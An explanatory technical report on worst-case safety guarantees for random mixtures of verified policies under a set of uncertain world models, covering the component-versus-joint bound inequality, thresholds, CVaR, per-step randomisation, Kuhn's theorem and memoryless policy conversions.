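# Worst-case guarantees for mixtures of verified policies when the world model is uncertain

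## Background: policies, world models and guarantees over a set of models

A worst-case guarantee for an AI system is a promise that the system will do at least a certain amount well, whichever model in a given set correctly describes the world. To get one, engineers fix the system's policy, the rule that picks its actions from what it has observed so far. They then write down a set of candidate world models, each a full specification of how the world responds to actions, and look for the model in which the policy scores lowest. The policy scores at least that well in every other model in the set.

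The guarantee is more complicated than for a single policy when a system has several policies, each with its own floor, and chooses at random which one to follow. This random choice also has a worst case, but how it relates to the separate floors isn't obvious, because the model in which one policy does worst may be harmless to another.

Most of the mathematics comes from operations research, where researchers have studied since the mid-2000s how to make decisions when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. This work matters for AI because of a more recent proposal in AI safety.

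### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the world model is a set of traffic scenarios, with models of other road users and the weather, and the specification is a "rulebook" of driving rules with an order of priority.

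Ordinary testing can show that a system fails, but testers who find no failure may have missed one. A proof covers every input, but only within the modelled world, and it can't repair a bad specification. A verifier checks only whether the system was built right. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, calls this verification and distinguishes it from validation, which checks whether the right system was built.

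Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the obvious worry that the world is too complicated to model well enough. They argue that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems correct, though explicit assumptions can still be false. More usefully, they add that a world model can and should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee gets weaker as the model gets vaguer.

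The 2024 definition already allows for sets of models, since it asks for a guarantee produced with a "(single, set of, or distribution of)" world models. A distribution suits Bayesian uncertainty, where one can assign a probability to each candidate model, while a set suits what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where one can list the candidates but cannot justify probabilities for them. Dalrymple and colleagues single out human behaviour as a case for this approach. The model may include a class of possible behaviours instead of an exact prediction of what a person will do, and the verifier must then check the specification for every behaviour in that class.

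Their formal appendix makes the pieces precise:

- A policy takes the sequence of past observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A specification gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permissible range.

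We can represent uncertainty about the world model as a list of complete models, or as one model with a set of possibilities at each state and action. These are not interchangeable, because a list can restrict which possibilities occur together, whereas the second form lets the possibilities at each state and action vary independently. The literature calls a set of the second kind rectangular.

The strength of the certificate depends on the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). They would accept only the top three levels as strong guarantees. At level 9, the verifier produces a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure relative to the world model is no higher than the number on the certificate and may well be lower.

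### Where the research stands in 2026

Formal proofs about software that used to take experts years now take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs are possible because the rules by which a processor executes code are known. No comparable rules are available for an agent that deals with people, markets or weather.

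There is also work on certifying AI systems themselves. A keynote in PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) presented formal frameworks that certify properties such as the security of generated code and the risk of catastrophic conversations. World models are harder to certify. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate prediction is not enough to infer safety, because errors in a model's observations, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and then persist through later updates.

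Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed the direction of the best-known funded programme in the area. In 2024 it set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and it hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to the speed of progress in frontier AI. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and proof, made cybersecurity its first application, and will finish at the end of 2027. It still aims for a framework that can accommodate both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

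Checking a policy against a whole set of models is an established technique in safe policy improvement, an area of machine learning. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes how a learning agent keeps every world model consistent with its data and accepts a new policy only if it can certify an improvement under all of them. Delgrange says these methods need a great deal of data and do not scale to general state spaces.

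### Policies and their values

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes (Grand-Clément, 2026), defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each move from one state to another, a table of transition probabilities, and a distribution for the starting state. For every state s and action a, the table lists the probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state.

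In most of what follows, the states, actions and rewards are known but the table is uncertain, so a world model M is one way of filling in the table.

A policy π can use the whole history: it assigns to each finite record of states and actions a probability distribution over the next action. A *stationary* policy depends only on the current state, and a stationary deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. An ordinary Markov decision process, with a single known table, always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. This no longer holds in general when there is a set of tables. Grand-Clément gives examples in which the best policy has to depend on the history, and others in which it has to randomise.

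A policy and a table together determine how likely each possible run of the process is. The value of the policy in the model is then the expected discounted return,

V(π, M) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards collected at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance, at every step, that the process stops and pays nothing more.

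For safety, the natural score is a probability. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that must eventually deliver a package without ever colliding with a worker or another robot. A run scores 1 if it meets that specification and 0 if it doesn't. The average score over runs is the probability that the robot behaves as specified, which can also serve as V(π, M). In both cases, the value is an average over runs and higher is better.

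Not every specification has this form. For example, a regulator could reasonably score a policy 1 if its probability of failure is below 0.1% and 0 otherwise, but this score is not an average over runs. A lottery that chooses with equal probability between a policy that never fails and one that fails in 1% of runs has a 0.5% probability of failure. It scores 0, although one of the two policies scores 1. Results about lotteries that hold when the value is an expected return or a probability therefore need not hold for pass/fail thresholds.

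### The worst case over a set of models

A transition table can be estimated from data by using the observed frequency of each transition as its probability. Grand-Clément points out that a policy's value depends on the table in a complicated way, and that a policy that does well under the estimated table may do badly under a similar one. To guard against this, an analyst can put a margin around each estimated probability and keep every table that stays within the margins. These tables form a model set, U. A model set can be infinite, like this one, or a short list of rival theories.

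The worst-case value of a policy is its lowest value over the set:

min over M in U of V(π, M).

If a policy meets its specification with probability 0.99 in one model and 0.90 in the only other, its worst-case value is 0.90, however far-fetched the model with the lower figure may seem. Someone who could attach odds to the two models might prefer to average them. The minimum does without odds, and that is both its strength and its cost, because one pessimistic model added to the set can drag the number down for everybody. (When U is infinite, a lowest value might in principle not exist. Grand-Clément proves that it does whenever U is compact, which for a set of tables means that it includes its own boundary.)

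People often describe the minimum as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an imagined opponent, called nature, picks the model from U that is worst for that policy. This is useful even if the world isn't hostile, because a floor that holds for the worst model in U holds for all the others. In the basic version, nature chooses one table before the run starts and keeps it throughout, while the policy can react to events during the run.

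### Why draw lots between policies

Suppose a flood authority and a farmers' association both have a stake in how a dam is operated. The authority favours a policy that keeps the reservoir low, to leave room for heavy rain, while the farmers favour one that keeps it full. A verifier has checked both policies against the same set of rainfall models. Keeping the reservoir half full might please neither side, and nobody has a certificate for that policy. Drawing lots between the two original policies at the start of the season, with odds of, say, 60 to 40, is a compromise both sides can understand, and it uses only verified policies.

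Lotteries are a standard device in bargaining theory because two options that cannot be blended give the parties very little to negotiate over, whereas the probability of choosing one over the other can take any value from 0 to 1. Research on guaranteed-safe AI also considers bargaining. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation, and Ammann lists "quantitative bargaining solutions" among the methods her programme aims to explore for combining different stakeholders' preferences.

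Randomising can serve as a compromise, but it can also raise the worst case, because there may be no single model that is bad for everything the system might do. However, Grand-Clément notes that a randomised policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which can be hard to explain to the people who have to apply the policy, for instance in medicine. A single public draw is probably easier to defend than a fresh one at every step, though a patient or farmer who loses the draw may disagree.

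A mixture is a lottery over component policies π₁, …, πₙ, with non-negative weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. Before the first action, the system draws one component, πᵢ with probability wᵢ, and follows it to the end of the run.

### A running example

A small example, which Grand-Clément uses throughout his notes, shows most of what can happen. It has three states: a starting state s₀, a good state G and a bad state B. In s₀ the system chooses between two actions. Action a₁ leads to G with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, and action a₂ swaps these probabilities. From G and B the process always returns to s₀, whatever the system does. Each visit to G gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0.

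The number p is either 0 or 1, so the model set contains two models. This is like having two unlabelled buttons, only one of which works, with wiring that stays the same for the whole run.

| Action in s₀ | Next state if p = 1 | Next state if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | G | B |
| a₂ | B | G |

Grand-Clément does not fix a value for the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a run that reaches G at every opportunity collects 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … ≈ 4.74, and a run that never reaches G collects 0, so every value in the example lies between 0 and about 4.74.

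Choosing an action would be easy if p were known. Two simple policies that don't require knowing p are to always take a₁ and to always take a₂. Suppose a verifier has computed each policy's worst-case value over the two models, and a single fair coin toss then decides which policy the system follows. Do the guarantees for the two policies imply a guarantee for this random choice, and if so, is their average the strongest possible guarantee?

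## Why a mixture's worst case is at least the average of its components' worst cases

The worst case of a fair coin toss between two verified policies is at least the average of the two policies' worst cases, but a stronger guarantee is often available. The entries in the example below are probabilities of meeting a safety specification.

| | Model A | Model B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
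| Policy 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Even mixture | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Both policies have a floor of 0.90, so the average of their floors is also 0.90, but the coin toss scores ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.945 in either model. Policy 1 scores 0.90 only in model B, and policy 2 only in model A. Averaging the floors counts both low scores, although only one of the models can be true.

The weighted average of the floors is the *component bound*, and the worst-case value of the mixture itself is the *joint bound*:

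component bound = Σ wᵢ · min over M of V(πᵢ, M)

joint bound = min over M of Σ wᵢ · V(πᵢ, M)

The joint bound minus the component bound is the *gap*, here 0.045.

### The proof and its assumptions

The joint bound is never below the component bound, and the proof takes four steps.

1. Pick any model M in U. The mixture's value in M is Σ wᵢ V(πᵢ, M).
2. For each component, V(πᵢ, M) is at least the minimum of V(πᵢ, ·) over U, because M is one of the models over which that minimum runs.
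3. The weights are not negative, so multiplying each of these inequalities by wᵢ and adding them up preserves the direction. The mixture's value in M is therefore at least the component bound.
4. The component bound does not depend on M. The inequality therefore holds for every model in U, including the one where the mixture does worst, and there the left-hand side is the joint bound.

The set U can have any shape, and the policies need not be optimal or even sensible. Step 1 uses most of the assumptions.

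The argument relies partly on the value being linear in the probabilities wᵢ of drawing each policy πᵢ. Expected returns and event probabilities are linear in this way because the mixture runs πᵢ with probability wᵢ, so its value is the average of the policies' values, weighted by wᵢ. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) notes this property for policies that see only part of the state and act for a fixed number of steps. Like this report, it defines a mixture as a single draw of one policy.

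Step 1 also applies the same M to every component. This is correct if there is one true world and the coin toss doesn't change it.

Finally, the draw that picks the policy must be independent of the model, so that the weights are the same in every model. If the coin picked policy 1 whenever model B was true and policy 2 whenever model A was true, the even mixture would score 0.90. The model may also be random, as long as it is drawn independently of the policy. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) shows, again by linearity, that the worst probability distribution over a list of models is no worse for a policy than the worst single model on the list.

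For costs, where lower is better, the inequality turns round. If C(π, M) is the expected cost of policy π in model M, then

max over M of Σ wᵢ C(πᵢ, M) ≤ Σ wᵢ · max over M of C(πᵢ, M).

This follows from substituting V = −C into the original inequality. The same argument applies to failure probabilities. Each policy in the table fails with probability at most 0.10, and the even mixture fails with probability at most 0.055.

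*The Value of Randomized Solutions in Mixed-Integer Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Delage and Saif, 2018) gives a small example of the cost version. A firm can open a depot in either of two towns at a cost f, and it pays c for each unit it has to ship to the other town. It knows only that total demand in the two towns will not exceed d. Wherever it builds, all the demand may turn up in the other town, so the worst-case cost is f + cd. If it tosses a coin to choose the town, the worst-case expected cost is f + cd/2, because the two towns can't both have demand d. When f equals cd, this saves 25%.

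### When the two bounds are equal

Subtracting the component bound from the mixture's value in a model M leaves

Σ wᵢ · [ V(πᵢ, M) − min over M′ of V(πᵢ, M′) ].

Each bracket is how much better policy πᵢ does in M than in its own worst model, so it is never negative. The gap is the smallest value of this sum over all M in U. The gap is zero exactly when one model in U is worst for every policy the lottery might pick, because only then is every bracket with a positive weight zero.

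"Exactly" requires U to be compact and the values to vary continuously with the model, so that each minimum exists. Otherwise the bounds can be equal without any worst model. For example, if two policies score 1/k and 2/k in model k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then both values and the mixture's value approach 0 as k grows. The gap is zero, but neither policy scores 0 in any model.

The mixture's worst case equals the average of its components' worst cases if the components have at least one worst model in common, even if their other worst models differ. This may happen more easily than it seems because, as Grand-Clément points out, a policy's worst transition table need not be unique, since the transitions from states the policy never visits can be anything. Suppose one delivery policy always takes the north road and another always takes the south road. If U contains a model in which both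 roads flood, that model may be worst for both policies, and randomising between them then adds nothing to the guarantee. If only one of the roads floods in each model in U, the mixture's worst case is better than the average.

Evaluating the formula at any single model M gives an upper limit on the gap. Suppose the first example also includes a model C, under which both policies score 0.91. The component bound stays at 0.90, but the joint bound falls from 0.945 to 0.91, so the gap shrinks from 0.045 to 0.01. The gap is small whenever there is a model under which every policy scores close to its own worst case.

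The joint bound also depends on the weights. In the original two-model example, with weight w on policy 1, it is 0.90 plus 0.09 times the smaller of w and 1 − w. For a 60:40 lottery, the bound is 0.936. The gap shrinks to zero as the weight on either policy approaches 1.

### What one shared world is worth

The component bound is also the exact worst case of a different problem. Suppose that each component could face a model of its own, M₁ for π₁, M₂ for π₂ and so on, with nature free to choose them separately. Each term of Σ wᵢ V(πᵢ, Mᵢ) then depends on a different model, so nature can minimise the sum by minimising each term by itself:

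min over M₁, …, Mₙ of Σ wᵢ V(πᵢ, Mᵢ) = Σ wᵢ · min over M of V(πᵢ, M).

The right-hand side is the component bound. The joint bound is the same minimisation with the added constraint that M₁ = M₂ = … = Mₙ. Adding a constraint cannot lower a minimum, which proves the inequality a second time. The gap between the two bounds is exactly how much the guarantee improves when we assume that all components face the same world.

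This assumption can fail in practice. In *Randomized Robust Price Optimization*, Guan and Mišić (2023) study retailers who randomise over price lists because they don't know how demand responds to prices. They suggest that a chain with 50 regions could carry out a lottery with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 by using one list in 10 regions, another in 15 and the third in 25. If the same demand model holds everywhere, average revenue per region is at least the joint bound. But customers in different regions may respond differently, and each list could end up in the regions that suit it least. If all the retailer knows is that each region's demand model is in U, only the component bound is guaranteed.

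In the running example with the two unlabelled buttons, the mixture's worst case is well above the component bound because both policies face the same world. Always taking a₁ earns about 4.74 if p = 1 and 0 if p = 0, and always taking a₂ earns the reverse. Both policies have a worst case of 0, so the component bound is 0. But p is fixed before the run, so a fair coin toss between the two policies earns about 2.37 on average in either case. The same holds for any p between 0 and 1, since the policies then earn about 4.74p and 4.74(1 − p), which average to 2.37.

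Requiring all components to face the same world improves the bound less when the components learn. For a similar three-state example, *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a policy that picks its first action at random, keeps to it if it leads to the good state, and otherwise switches permanently to the other action. This is an even mixture of two policies, one that tries a₁ first and one that tries a₂ first. With the numbers of the running example, a wrong first guess loses only the first reward of 0.9, so each policy's worst case, and therefore the component bound, is about 3.84. The joint bound is about 4.29. Both bounds are much better than before, and the gap between them has shrunk from 2.37 to 0.45.

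### Thresholds and component checks

Suppose a regulator requires a safety probability of at least 0.93 in every model. Policies 1 and 2 each have a worst case of 0.90 and fail, but their even mixture has a worst case of 0.945 and passes.

Checking the components one by one is therefore sound but incomplete. If every component reaches the 0.93 threshold in every model, so does every mixture of them, because an average of numbers that are all at least 0.93 is at least 0.93. But a mixture may still pass when some of its components fail, and a verifier that checks only each component's worst case would wrongly reject it.

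In any given model, a mixture can't score higher than its best component. So if all the components fall short in some model in U, every mixture of them falls short there too.

A mixture can have a lower worst case than its best component, even though the inequality holds. If one policy scores 0.95 in both models and another scores 0.90 in both, an even mixture scores 0.925 in both. This equals the average of the two worst cases, but the first policy alone is the better choice when it is available.

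Checking components separately can even be unsound when the score isn't linear in the draw. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common measure in finance, is the average of the worst part of the distribution of outcomes, such as the worst half. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, compare a certain loss of 1 with a gamble that loses 2 with probability 25% and nothing otherwise. Both average a loss of 1 over the worst half. A coin toss between them loses 2 with probability 12.5% and 1 with probability 50%, so its average over the worst half is 1.25. With a limit of 1.1, both options would pass but the coin toss would fail, even though only one model is involved.

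### When a lottery beats every single choice

The inequality compares a mixture with the average of its components. Most of the research is on the harder question of whether the best lottery can beat the best single choice.

A lottery can't beat the best single option if the probabilities are known and the aim is to maximise the mean, because the lottery's mean is an average of the options' means. Delage and colleagues prove that lotteries also offer no advantage under expected utility, CVaR, value at risk (a quantile of the losses) or a combination of mean and variance. The same is true of any convex risk measure if the set of options is convex, meaning that the decision maker can blend any two options in any proportion. The blend is then at least as good as the corresponding lottery.

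Under some measures, randomising does help even when the probabilities are known. The paper's example is a manager who must pick one of five projects, each with a good and a bad outcome that are equally likely. She judges risk by the mean semi-variance, which subtracts the mean payoff from the average squared shortfall below that mean, so lower is better. The best single project scores −0.53. A lottery that picks one of the safer projects with 81% probability and a much riskier one with 19% probability scores −0.69, although the riskier project alone scores 1.13.

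The paper finds the same effect with mean semi-deviation, so the effect does not depend on a flaw in mean semi-variance, which can rate a payoff as riskier than another that is never higher. Mean semi-deviation avoids this flaw if the penalty on shortfalls is not too heavy.

*Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) gives another example that suggests how such effects arise. Its risk score is the larger of two measures of cost. One gives extra weight to the worst 10% of outcomes, and the other averages the worst half. Two options each score 1.4, one because of the first measure and the other because of the second, while an even lottery between them scores 1.2. Each option does badly on a different measure, so the two measures play much the same part as models A and B in the safety example.

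When the probabilities are uncertain, randomising can help even someone who cares only about the mean. *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction for problems such as setting prices and ordering stock, where randomising is unnecessary if the distribution is known but matters if many distributions fit the available information.

Delage and colleagues illustrate this by making the projects' success probabilities uncertain, with a limit on how far they can move in total. Within that limit, any one of the three most lucrative projects can be certain to fail, but not all three at once. The best single project guarantees a mean of $0.50 million. The best lottery chooses among the three lucrative projects with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23%, and guarantees a mean of $1.48 million.

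Based on the paper's figures, the three projects' worst cases are losses of $0.05 million, $0.10 million and $0.51 million. Their weighted average, which is the component bound for this lottery, is a loss of about $0.17 million. The lottery actually guarantees nearly three times as much as the best single project, but the separate guarantees alone do not rule out an average loss.

Their general theorem is that for every risk measure that takes the worst case over distributions and meets a mild continuity condition, some decision problem has a lottery that strictly beats every single choice. The proof uses an urn with balls of K colours in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball, and loses $1 if the colours match but wins $1 otherwise. Whatever colour the player names, all the balls might be that colour, so the worst case is a certain loss. A player who names a colour at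 random loses with probability 1/K, whatever the proportions. With ten colours, naming one at random raises the guaranteed mean from −$1 to $0.80.

This is an existence theorem, and the urn is built to favour randomising, so we can't infer from it how often real problems resemble the urn. The benefit of randomising depends partly on whether the options can be blended. Delage and Saif show that, for convex costs and convex risk measures, a lottery's benefit is at most the gain from allowing fractional decisions, such as half a depot in each town. The two are equal when the aim is to minimise the worst-case mean and the cost is a linear function of the decision plus a constant, so in that case a lottery provides the full benefit of a compromise that can't be built.

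Guan and Mišić also identify pricing problems in which randomising does not improve the worst case. In one, the retailer can choose any blend of two price lists, and revenue is a concave function of prices in every demand model, so a blend earns at least the average of what the two lists earn separately. In another, the retailer has a finite menu of price lists, but there is a saddle point, meaning a list and a demand model such that no other list earns more under that model and no other model gives that list lower revenue.

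When randomising helps, the benefit varies a lot. In problems that Guan and Mišić built from real grocery sales data, the best lottery raised worst-case revenue by up to 92% over the best fixed prices. Delage and Saif found improvements of up to 31% when assigning tasks and smaller ones when siting depots. These are the largest figures, so they are a poor guide to a typical problem.

The best lottery can consist entirely of policies that aren't the best in any model. Brice and colleagues give an example with two possible environments and four actions, a, b, c and d. Action b is best in one environment and a in the other, and an even lottery between them guarantees 0.5. An even lottery between c and d guarantees 0.75, although neither is the best action in either environment. A designer who drew lots only among the best policies for each model would miss the lottery between c and d.

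### An experiment with network interdiction

*The Value of Randomized Strategies in Distributionally Robust Risk Averse Network Interdiction* (Sadana and Delage, 2020) measures how often a lottery helps and by how much. In the paper's model, a law-enforcement agency can close a limited number of routes in a smuggling network. The smugglers see which routes are closed and send as much as they can through the rest. The agency isn't certain of the routes' capacities, and it wants to minimise the worst-case CVaR of the flow.

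CVaR isn't linear in the draw, so the result depends on when one averages over the coin toss. In the paper's example, a river has two tunnels and a bridge, and the agency can close two of the three. To add numbers to this example, suppose each tunnel carries 10 and the bridge carries 9. Repairs will cut the flow through one tunnel by 5, but nobody knows which one, and there is a 50% chance that snow will cut the flow over the bridge by 5.

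If the agency closes both tunnels, the remaining flow is 9 or 4 with equal probability. If it closes the bridge and one tunnel chosen by coin toss, the flow is 10 or 5 with equal probability, which is worse. But a method that first averages over the coin toss and then applies CVaR to the worst half of outcomes scores the random plan at 7.5 and the better plan at 9, because it leaves out the risk the coin toss creates. Sadana and Delage therefore apply CVaR to the random draw and the capacities together.

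Their main comparison used a small grid with four rows and two columns, in which the agency could close one link. For each of six levels of uncertainty, they generated 100 test cases with 20 capacity scenarios each. The uncertainty level limits how far the scenarios' probabilities may move, in total, from 1/20 each. For every test case, they calculated the best single closure and the best lottery, measuring outcomes by CVaR over the worst 95%, which is close to the ordinary mean.

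| Uncertainty level | Cases (out of 100) in which the lottery helped | Cases in which it helped by 1% or more | Average benefit where it was 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 2.09% |
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 3.48% |
| 10 | 22 | 10 | 4.45% |
| 20 | 22 | 8 | 4.67% |

The lottery never helped when the probabilities were known, as CVaR theory predicts. It helped more often as uncertainty grew, but even at the highest levels a single closure was just as good in 78 cases out of 100. The two highest levels are effectively the same because both allow any probabilities over the 20 scenarios. The small differences between those two rows come from the random test cases.

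Both strategies were then tested on 100,000 fresh scenarios from the true distribution in each of the 26 cases with a benefit of at least 1%. The lottery had the lower CVaR in all 26, by an average of 17% to 19% at the three highest levels of uncertainty. This is a larger benefit than the guarantees had suggested, and some evidence that lotteries can also protect against errors from small samples. But the test covered only cases in which the lottery had already done well, on one small artificial network, so the figures don't show what an agency would gain by randomising routinely.

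## Drawing once at the start versus randomising at every step

The component bound assumes that the system draws one policy before its first action and follows it to the end. An engineer could easily implement "60% policy 1, 40% policy 2" by instead drawing a policy at every step and taking its action, but the bound doesn't cover this per-step randomisation.

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle in two steps, and the run is safe only if it goes left both times or right both times. "Always left" and "always right" are safe in every model, so each has a worst-case value of 1, and so does any mixture that draws one of them at the start. A robot that tosses a fair coin at each step goes in two different directions, and so fails, in half of its runs in every model, even though each step copies a policy that never fails. If ten steps had to match, it would succeed in one run out of 512.

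The proof of the inequality requires the value to be linear in the weights, and it isn't when the robot randomises at every step. If the robot goes left with probability x at the first step and y at the second, the run is safe with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), which contains the product xy. Grand-Clément finds the same kind of product in a five-state example and notes that longer tasks produce higher-order products.

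Per-step randomisation isn't always worse. If the task required one step left and one step right, both policies and every mixture of them would always fail, while flipping a fresh coin at each step would succeed half the time. In the running example with the two buttons, the mixture and a fresh coin at each visit to s₀ both earn about 2.37 on average in either model, because each press earns its reward separately and the process returns to s₀ anyway. But the mixture earns either 4.74 or nothing, while fresh coins usually earn something in between.

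We can treat the robot's fresh coins as a lottery over four complete plans: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right, each with probability ¼. The inequality applies to that lottery and gives ¼ × (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = ½, but the problem is that nobody verified two of the four plans.

### Kuhn's theorem

A system can randomise at every step and still reproduce the mixture exactly, as long as it takes its own past actions into account. The robot, for example, can toss a coin to choose its first action and then keep repeating that action.

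Kuhn's theorem (1953), a result from game theory, says that if a player has perfect recall, every lottery over complete plans has an equivalent strategy that randomises at every step, and vice versa. Perfect recall means that the player never forgets what they have observed or done. A card player can have it without knowing the other hands. *Different strokes in randomised strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) gives the formula for the step-by-step strategy. The probability of an action is the total weight of the plans that fit the history so far and take that action next, divided by the total weight of all plans that fit the history.

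The components of a mixture may themselves randomise, so a component can fit the history to a greater or lesser degree. Let h be a history s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, and let hₖ be the part of it up to state sₖ. Write

Aᵢ(h) = πᵢ(a₀ | h₀) · πᵢ(a₁ | h₁) · … · πᵢ(aₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁)

for the probability that πᵢ would have taken all the actions so far, given the states it met. The weight of component i after h is then

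wᵢ(h) = wᵢ Aᵢ(h) / Σⱼ wⱼ Aⱼ(h),

and the step-by-step policy takes action a with probability Σᵢ wᵢ(h) πᵢ(a | h). If the denominator is zero, the history can't occur under the mixture, and the policy may do anything there.

For example, suppose two components have equal starting weights, and one goes left with probability 0.8 at every step and the other with probability 0.3. The first step goes left with probability 0.55. After a left, the weight of the first component rises to 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73, so the second step goes left with probability 0.66. After a right, its weight falls to about 0.22, so the second step goes left with probability 0.41. Two lefts in a row have probability 0.55 × 0.66 ≈ 0.365, which is also the average of 0.8² and 0.3². Drawing a component afresh at each step with the original weights would give 0.55² ≈ 0.30.

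### Why the weights are the same in every model

No transition probabilities appear in these weights, which matters a great deal when the model is uncertain. To see why they drop out, start from the probability of a history h when the system follows πᵢ in model M. It is Aᵢ(h) · T(h, M), where T(h, M) multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probability of every transition in h. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lottery drew πᵢ, given h, is

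wᵢ Aᵢ(h) T(h, M) / Σⱼ wⱼ Aⱼ(h) T(h, M).

The factor T(h, M) is the same for every component, so it cancels and leaves wᵢ(h). A policy affects the world only through its actions, so once we know which actions the system took, the states that followed give no further evidence about which component is running.

It remains to check that the step-by-step policy really reproduces the mixture. Its probability of taking action aₖ after hₖ is

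Σᵢ wᵢ Aᵢ(hₖ₊₁) / Σᵢ wᵢ Aᵢ(hₖ).

When we multiply these fractions over all the steps, each numerator cancels the next denominator. The first denominator is the sum of the starting weights, which is 1, so the product is Σᵢ wᵢ Aᵢ(h). Multiplying by T(h, M) gives the probability of h under the mixture, for every history h and every model M in U.

The two policies therefore produce the same distribution over runs in every model, so both have the joint bound as their worst-case value. They also have the same score on measures such as CVaR when these are applied to whole runs. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) states the same equivalence for policies that see only part of the state and act for a fixed number of steps. The equivalence also holds when nature is adaptive, as long as nature sees only the history and not the draw.

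### A memoryless conversion that depends on the model

Textbooks offer a simpler conversion, to a policy that looks only at the current state. It uses *state-action frequencies*. The frequency μ(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting for γᵗ. In a given model, the expected return is the sum of each frequency times the expected reward for that state and action, so two policies with equal frequencies have equal returns. The memoryless policy takes action a in state s with probability

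μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b).

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that this policy has the same frequencies as the original whenever γ is below 1, however complicated the original was. The paper applies the result to a policy drawn at random at the start of each run, which is a mixture. The conversion is attractive because the new policy needs no memory.

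However, policies with the same frequencies can produce different runs. Laroche and colleagues give an example with a single state, where one action continues and the other stops. If a policy continues twice and then stops, with γ = 0.9, the matching memoryless policy stops with probability about 0.30 at every step, so its runs vary in length. In the robot example, if the state doesn't record the first move, the memoryless policy that matches the even mixture's frequencies flips a fresh fair coin at every step. It goes left as often as the mixture does but still fails half the time. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* explains that this happens because actions under a mixture are no longer conditionally independent given the states. Making the first move part of the state repairs this, since even a memoryless policy can then coordinate its steps, as Bovy and colleagues note.

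If the state doesn't record past actions, the matching memoryless policy can also differ between models. For example, suppose an even mixture combines π₁, which plays a in the starting state s₀, with π₂, which plays b there. Both actions lead either to the same state s₁ or to a safe end state. In the first model, a reaches s₁ with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. In the second model, these probabilities are swapped. At s₁, π₁ plays c and π₂ plays d, and then the run ends.

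In the first model, the mixture reaches s₁ through π₁ with probability 0.45 and through π₂ with probability 0.05, so a matching memoryless policy must follow π₁ at s₁ with probability 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.1 in the second model, so no memoryless policy matches the mixture in both. The history-dependent policy from Kuhn's theorem does match it in both models, because it plays c if it played a before and d if it played b.

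The wrong conversion can destroy a guarantee. Suppose that every run is safe, except that playing c at s₁ causes an accident in the second model. The probabilities of a safe run are then:

| Policy | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 1 | 0.90 |
| π₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Even mixture | 1 | 0.95 |
| Memoryless policy matched in the first model | 1 | 0.55 |

The component bound is 0.95, and the mixture meets it. The memoryless policy has the same frequencies as the mixture in the first model, but in the second it causes an accident in 45% of runs instead of 5%. This is because it reaches s₁ half the time and plays c there with probability 0.9. In the mixture, the component that plays c rarely reaches s₁.

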